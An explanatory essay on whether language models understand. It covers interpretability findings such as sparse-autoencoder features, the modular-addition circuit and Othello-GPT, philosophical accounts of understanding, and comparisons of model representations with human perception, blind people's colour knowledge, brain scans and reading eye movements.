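In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has activations, so the features overlap. To separate them, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a small selection out of millions of possible features. The bridge feature responded even to pictures of the bridge and reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for famous landmarks. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and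 asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but such an extreme setting doesn't show how much the feature normally contributes.

At the level of facts, Claude 3.5 uses at least two routes to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, while the name activates features for basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The model adds the two together to get the answer. Othello-GPT also belongs at this level, but the facts it represents change with each move.

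The best example of a network learning a principle is a tiny one that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised the sums it was trained on and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers had penalised large weights, which gave one compact method a lower penalty than thousands of stored answers.

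The method treats each number as an angle on a circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their angles and then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113) over several values of *k*

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network used five values of *k*. The table shows the calculation for 55 + 71 with three values picked for illustration.

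| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.61 | 1.38 |
| 70 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

14 would do almost as well as 13 with *k* = 1 alone, and so would 70 with *k* = 2 alone, but only 13 does well on all three.

The researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training and found that this circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The network's accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect once most of those answers were gone. In terms of the falling-object example, the network began as LOOK-UP and ended as EQUATION. This is about as clear a case of understanding in the model sense as anyone has found, although it covers only one operation on 113 numbers.

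### Good and bad methods side by side

Large models don't usually replace a poor method with a good one so neatly. Beckmann and Queloz find that these models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow rules of thumb to compact procedures, and that many of these run at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses two parallel processes to add 36 and 59.

Even Othello-GPT uses shortcuts alongside its internal board. It has narrow rules that apply only when someone has just played a particular square, and "clock neurons" that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut often works. But editing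 the internal board near the end of the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network was apparently using both the board and the shortcut.

A model can also contain a good method but answer using a bad one. In studies of logical reasoning, researchers found a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements were sometimes overrode it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, reject it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

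Finding a good circuit shows that a model can handle a problem properly, but not how often it will. To find out how often, an examiner still needs to test the model on many varied questions, or needs a way to check which mechanism produced each answer.

### Whether an inner model is enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three cases to argue that a system can have an accurate inner model of the world and still fall short of human understanding. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

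The first example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. You set up 641 dominoes as the input and push the first one. You notice that a certain domino never fell and ask why. A model that tracks every domino can answer that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either, and so on back to the start. The better answer is that 641 is prime, but a record of which dominoes fell contains nothing about primes.

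The second concerns mathematical proofs. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked each step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares without feeling that they understand it.

The third is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi say that this person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

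The domino case is the weakest of these. It counts against a model that represents only individual dominoes, but a better model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if defenders can add any abstract concept to the model, the claim that understanding requires a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute. That would be a problem if people added the concept only after seeing the right answer. But researchers could look for a feature that represents primality, change it and see whether the prediction about the last domino also changes.

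The other two cases are more persuasive. Lean can check every step of a proof, yet nobody thinks it understands mathematics, because it lacks any idea of what the proof is for. A defender could say that a mathematician also models the problem and the possible ways to attack it. That may be true, but then it matters which things a system models, and "it has a world model" is too vague to settle whether it understands.

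In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn deliberately sets a lower standard. On this account, a system understands a property of a subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably linked to the subject and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it describes the data more briefly than a full list would and predicts better than chance. Understanding therefore comes in degrees. The network that learned Kepler's ellipses understands a fair amount about where planets will be, even if it understands nothing about why they will be there.

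Freeborn also proposes that deep learning systems typically have "fractured understanding", meaning they have many pieces of knowledge that each work within limits, but the pieces don't match the natural divisions of the subject and few general principles connect them. This proposal fits the evidence from Othello and the planets well. It doesn't contradict Gupta and Pruthi, because Freeborn doesn't claim that meeting this standard amounts to full scientific understanding.

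Freeborn also warns that whether a language model understands language and whether it understands the world are separate questions that need different evidence. A Golden Gate Bridge feature might represent the bridge itself or how people write about it, and a probe trained on sentences can't easily distinguish the two.

### Turning activity back into words

All these methods work best when researchers already know the answer. An Othello game has a definite board and gravity has a known law, so researchers can check a probe's output against them. For "rude" or "generous", somebody has to label the training examples, and the probe learns that person's judgments. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but someone still has to look at the passages that activate a feature and decide what they have in common. This can go wrong. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders can find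 seemingly meaningful features even in networks with random weights.

Nobody is close to fully explaining large models. Anthropic writes on the index page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes much of this research, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Nanda said in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had turned to a more pragmatic approach, and the team now works on tasks that bear on AI safety and that it can test on today's models.

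Another approach is to translate a model's activity into text. In December 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. An examiner could use an oracle for questions whose answers a program can't grade. For example, if a prompt describes a manager who praises only a colleague's punctuality, the examiner could ask the oracle how the model interprets the praise before the model starts to reply.

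But the answer would be in human language, so it would have the same faults as other answers in language. The translator has also learned from human text, and it may write something fluent and plausible whether or not the activations support it. Readers may fill in the gaps as charitably as they do with any other reply. A new problem is that the translator can add its own knowledge. If the activations reveal only that the passage is about a lukewarm reference, the translator can supply the standard explanation of faint praise from its own training, and the examiner would then credit the model being tested with what the translator knows.

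Researchers can check a translation of the activations against the network, which they can't do with an ordinary conversation. They can give a second translator only the text of the conversation, and if it does just as well, the activations have added nothing. They can also edit the activations so that the remark should read as sincere praise, and see whether both the translation and the model's reply change to match. If only the translation changes, it describes something the model doesn't use.

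## Comparisons with human perception, reading and brain activity

People are the only clear example of something that understands language, so researchers often judge models by how closely they resemble people. Some compare what models and people know about colours, smells and movements. Others compare a model's internal activity with brain scans, or its predictions with people's eye movements as they read. But a model could match people closely by copying human answers, and a poor match might only mean that the model works differently.

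### Colour, pitch and taste from text

Most sighted people would say that red looks more like orange than like blue. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether models trained only on text also learn such similarities. They used 18 common English colour words and a map of colours on which distance reflects how different two colours look to people.

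They couldn't compare a model's vectors with the map directly, so they compared similarities between pairs of colors. Suppose the vectors give similarities of 0.9 for red and orange, 0.7 for red and blue, and 0.6 for orange and blue, while the map gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The numbers differ, but the pairs are in the same order, so the rankings agree perfectly. This method, called representational similarity analysis, also works for ratings and brain scans.

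BERT, a Google model from 2018, was given the colour words in simple sentences. The agreement between its best layer and the map was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means they matched about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more alike. A much simpler program, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, scored 0.23. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours on the map, so it wasn't an accident, but these models had learned only roughly how colours look.

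Later models did much better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three human ratings as examples, then asked them to rate how similar two things were. The table shows how well the best model's ratings correlated with people's and, where the researchers could measure it, how well people's ratings correlated with one another.

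| What the model rated | Best model and people | People and other people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | not measured |
| Colours | 0.89 | not measured |
| Consonants | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Taste | 0.54 | not measured |
| Sound of musical instruments | 0.42 | not measured |

The three highest correlations are for things that people can write down as numbers. The researchers gave colours as codes such as #FF0000, whose digits specify amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could do well by comparing digits. But comparing numbers can't fully explain the results for pitch. A note at 440 hertz is numerically closer to one at 831 than to one at 880, but people hear 440 and 880 as more alike because they are an octave apart. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly one octave. The models could have learned this from books about music, which contain a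 lot of information about how notes sound.

### Features tied to the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered far more of the vocabulary, using about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six concerned the senses, and five concerned movement. For "flower", for example, people had rated how much they experience it by smelling and how much through actions of the torso. The table gives the number of features on which a model matched individual people about as well as people matched one another.

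| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the results were worst for movement. People may not write much about it, since hardly anyone mentions that you open a drawer with your hand. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

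GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with sight, including touch and how easy something is to picture. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images probably helped, but the models also differed in other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no bigger for colours than for pitch or taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images don't seem to be necessary.

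When the researchers asked how much the model itself experienced a word through sensing or moving, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The scores therefore measure a model's knowledge of what people experience, and don't show whether the model experiences anything.

Xu's co-author Minghua Wu led a follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. The model's agreement with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although it still had no sense organs or body. Training on Dutch ratings raised its agreement on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

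The model may already have had much of this information from its training text, and learned from the ratings how to express it. The gains on movement and across languages fit that explanation. But training on similar information in a question-and-answer format hardly improved its ratings, so it may also have learned how people tend to fill in rating scales. Either way, the gaming problem also applies to humanlike ratings.

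A second follow-up found that newer models contain more information about human experience than their answers include. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list what they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and measured how well the models matched people from word to word. The best correlation was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably better.

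When the researchers instead named the features and asked for ratings, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. The 0.97 is a demanding standard because it compares group averages, which a single person's lists would match less well. It is also unclear how the lists relate to understanding, since someone who hears "art" and thinks of "creativity" before any particular concert hasn't misunderstood the word.

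### What blind people know about colour

A person who has been blind from birth also learns about colour from other people's words. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about causes involving colour. This makes it possible to say what a model's knowledge of colour implies:

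1. A person blind from birth can know that red is nearer to orange than to blue.
2. That person has never seen a colour.
3. So this knowledge doesn't require sight, and having it isn't evidence of having seen anything.

A model that reproduces the colour wheel has therefore learned how colours relate to one another, but this doesn't show that it grasps "red" in the experiential sense. Never having seen red doesn't rule out understanding the word in some other sense, though. Hardly anyone thinks that blind people who have never seen red lack all understanding of colour words, because they can explain why drivers stop at a red light or why a bride might object to a guest in white.

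Blind people's knowledge differs from sighted people's in some areas. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both blind and sighted people ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants thought bears were bigger than cows. Most cows weigh more than most bears, so the sighted participants' answer wasn't obviously better. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that the two groups agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about the colours of manufactured things whose colour has no function. People have more reason to mention that stop signs are red than to mention the colour of a stapler.

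In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. These participants knew that strawberries are red, but colour is not much use to them for telling fruit apart. The models in Chlapanis's study were similar in that they could rate features they seldom mentioned unprompted.

The comparison with blind people is limited because they have bodies and several other senses. They know what it is to feel the sun's warmth or bite into a strawberry, and can connect much of what they hear about colour to experiences like these. Their case shows that someone can understand nearly everything while lacking one sense, but not that a system could do so while lacking all of them.

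### Sentences in the brain

Even if a model and a person know the same things, they may process sentences differently. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" has the same words as "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", but describes a different event. For *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences, many of which varied in this way. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the scans with several ways of representing a sentence. The table gives the results for the brain's language areas, using only the 918 pairs of sentences built from similar sets of words.

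| How the sentences were compared | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Vectors from five transformer models | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 |
| Word vectors grouped by role (who, what, to whom) | 0.070 |
| People's own ratings of similarity | close to 0 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too much alike. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found a similar weakness in four models, whose overall measure of sentence similarity didn't reflect who did what to whom.

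These results are weak evidence against understanding. Even the best correlation is tiny, but people's own judgments of similarity hardly matched the brain scans either, so the human raters would also fail a test of understanding based on matching these scans. Fodor and colleagues think the raters' judgments matched poorly partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner, who were a different group, read them one at a time.

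The best-performing method also relied on GPT-4 to label the role of each part of a sentence. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its ratings for these pairs correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than for any other method. Fodor and colleagues claim that transformers don't combine information about roles into a representation of the whole sentence as the brain does. They say they haven't shown that transformers fail to represent roles.

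Other brain research has found a closer resemblance. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) describes a study in which later brain responses to a spoken story matched deeper layers of a language model. The two findings are compatible, because this study concerns the order of processing, and a story rarely requires listeners to distinguish sentences made of the same words.

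### Going back to reread

"Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation" is a garden-path sentence. Most readers first assume that the suspect changed the file, then reach "deserves" and have to rethink. A comma after "changed" prevents the mistake. One theory holds that the difficulty is just a matter of how unexpected "deserves" is. Researchers measure this as

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

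so a word with a 1 in 8 chance of coming next has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*. They tracked the eye movements of 368 people and calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using several types of language model. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows people down, then predicted how people would read the difficult ones. The table compares three types of garden-path sentence with versions that can't mislead.

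| Effect of the misleading wording | Readers | Closest prediction from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the key word when reading on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back from the key word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in looking back from the next word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time after looking back from the next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models predicted forward reading quite well but failed badly on rereading. Better estimates of surprisal are unlikely to fix this. The most surprising word in the test sentences had a surprisal of 25 bits, which is a probability of about 1 in 34 million. Even at the highest rate, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, it would add only 310 milliseconds of reading time.

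Larger models predicted human reading less well, probably because fewer words are unexpected to a model trained on so much text. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found the same trend in ordinary reading and showed that it wasn't because the models had already seen the texts. So as models get better at predicting language, their expectations match human reading less well, which complicates using similarity to people as a measure of understanding.

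Timkey and colleagues used the models as measuring instruments to test a theory about people. Their results show that people do something more than predict words. They don't show whether a model works out what deserves investigation, because the probability of "deserves" isn't an interpretation of the sentence. An examiner could find out by asking the model. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters.

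Rereading may not be a clear sign of understanding in people either. *Retracing the garden-path* (2024) found that when people reread garden-path sentences, they more often seem to be confirming an interpretation than revising it. A model may have less need to go back, because it can draw on all the earlier words at every step. Timkey and colleagues tested two models that randomly lose access to earlier words, but these predicted rereading no better.

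### Whether understanding has to be like ours

Some researchers think that such differences count against understanding. According to one influential theory, people understand a sentence partly by re-creating in their brains the experience of seeing or doing what it describes. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, argues that if this is a necessary part of human comprehension, it seems fair to deny that text-only models understand language, or at least that what they do is equivalent to human comprehension. Another worry, which also applies to exams written for people, is that a system may fail in unexpected places if it organises its concepts differently from humans.

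Others think the differences show only that models understand in another way. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that experts still disagree about how much human concepts depend on the senses, so lacking senses doesn't automatically mean a model can't understand. People's concepts can also differ without anyone misunderstanding. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Marjieh and colleagues found that Russian and English speakers divide up the same colours differently. GPT-4 also divides them differently when asked in Russian than when asked in English.

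For understanding in the ability and model senses, the second view is more convincing. GPT-4 can tell who brought what to whom, whether or not it represents the sentence as a brain does. A psychologist who wants to use a language model to explain how people read has good reason to require that it process language as people do, but someone who wants to know whether it understood the sentence doesn't. For understanding in the experiential sense, differences in processing may matter more. Matching answers can't settle whether a model has this kind of understanding, because blind people can match sighted people's answers about colour without having seen any.

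Similarity to human answers matters when the question is about people themselves, because then the human answer is the correct one. A model that underestimates how much knitting involves the hands is wrong about knitting. But a poor rating may not affect anything else the model does. An examiner could check by asking it to suggest hobbies for someone with a broken wrist. If it recommends audiobooks and warns against knitting, it has understood what matters despite its low rating, but if it recommends knitting, the rating reflected a real gap in its understanding.
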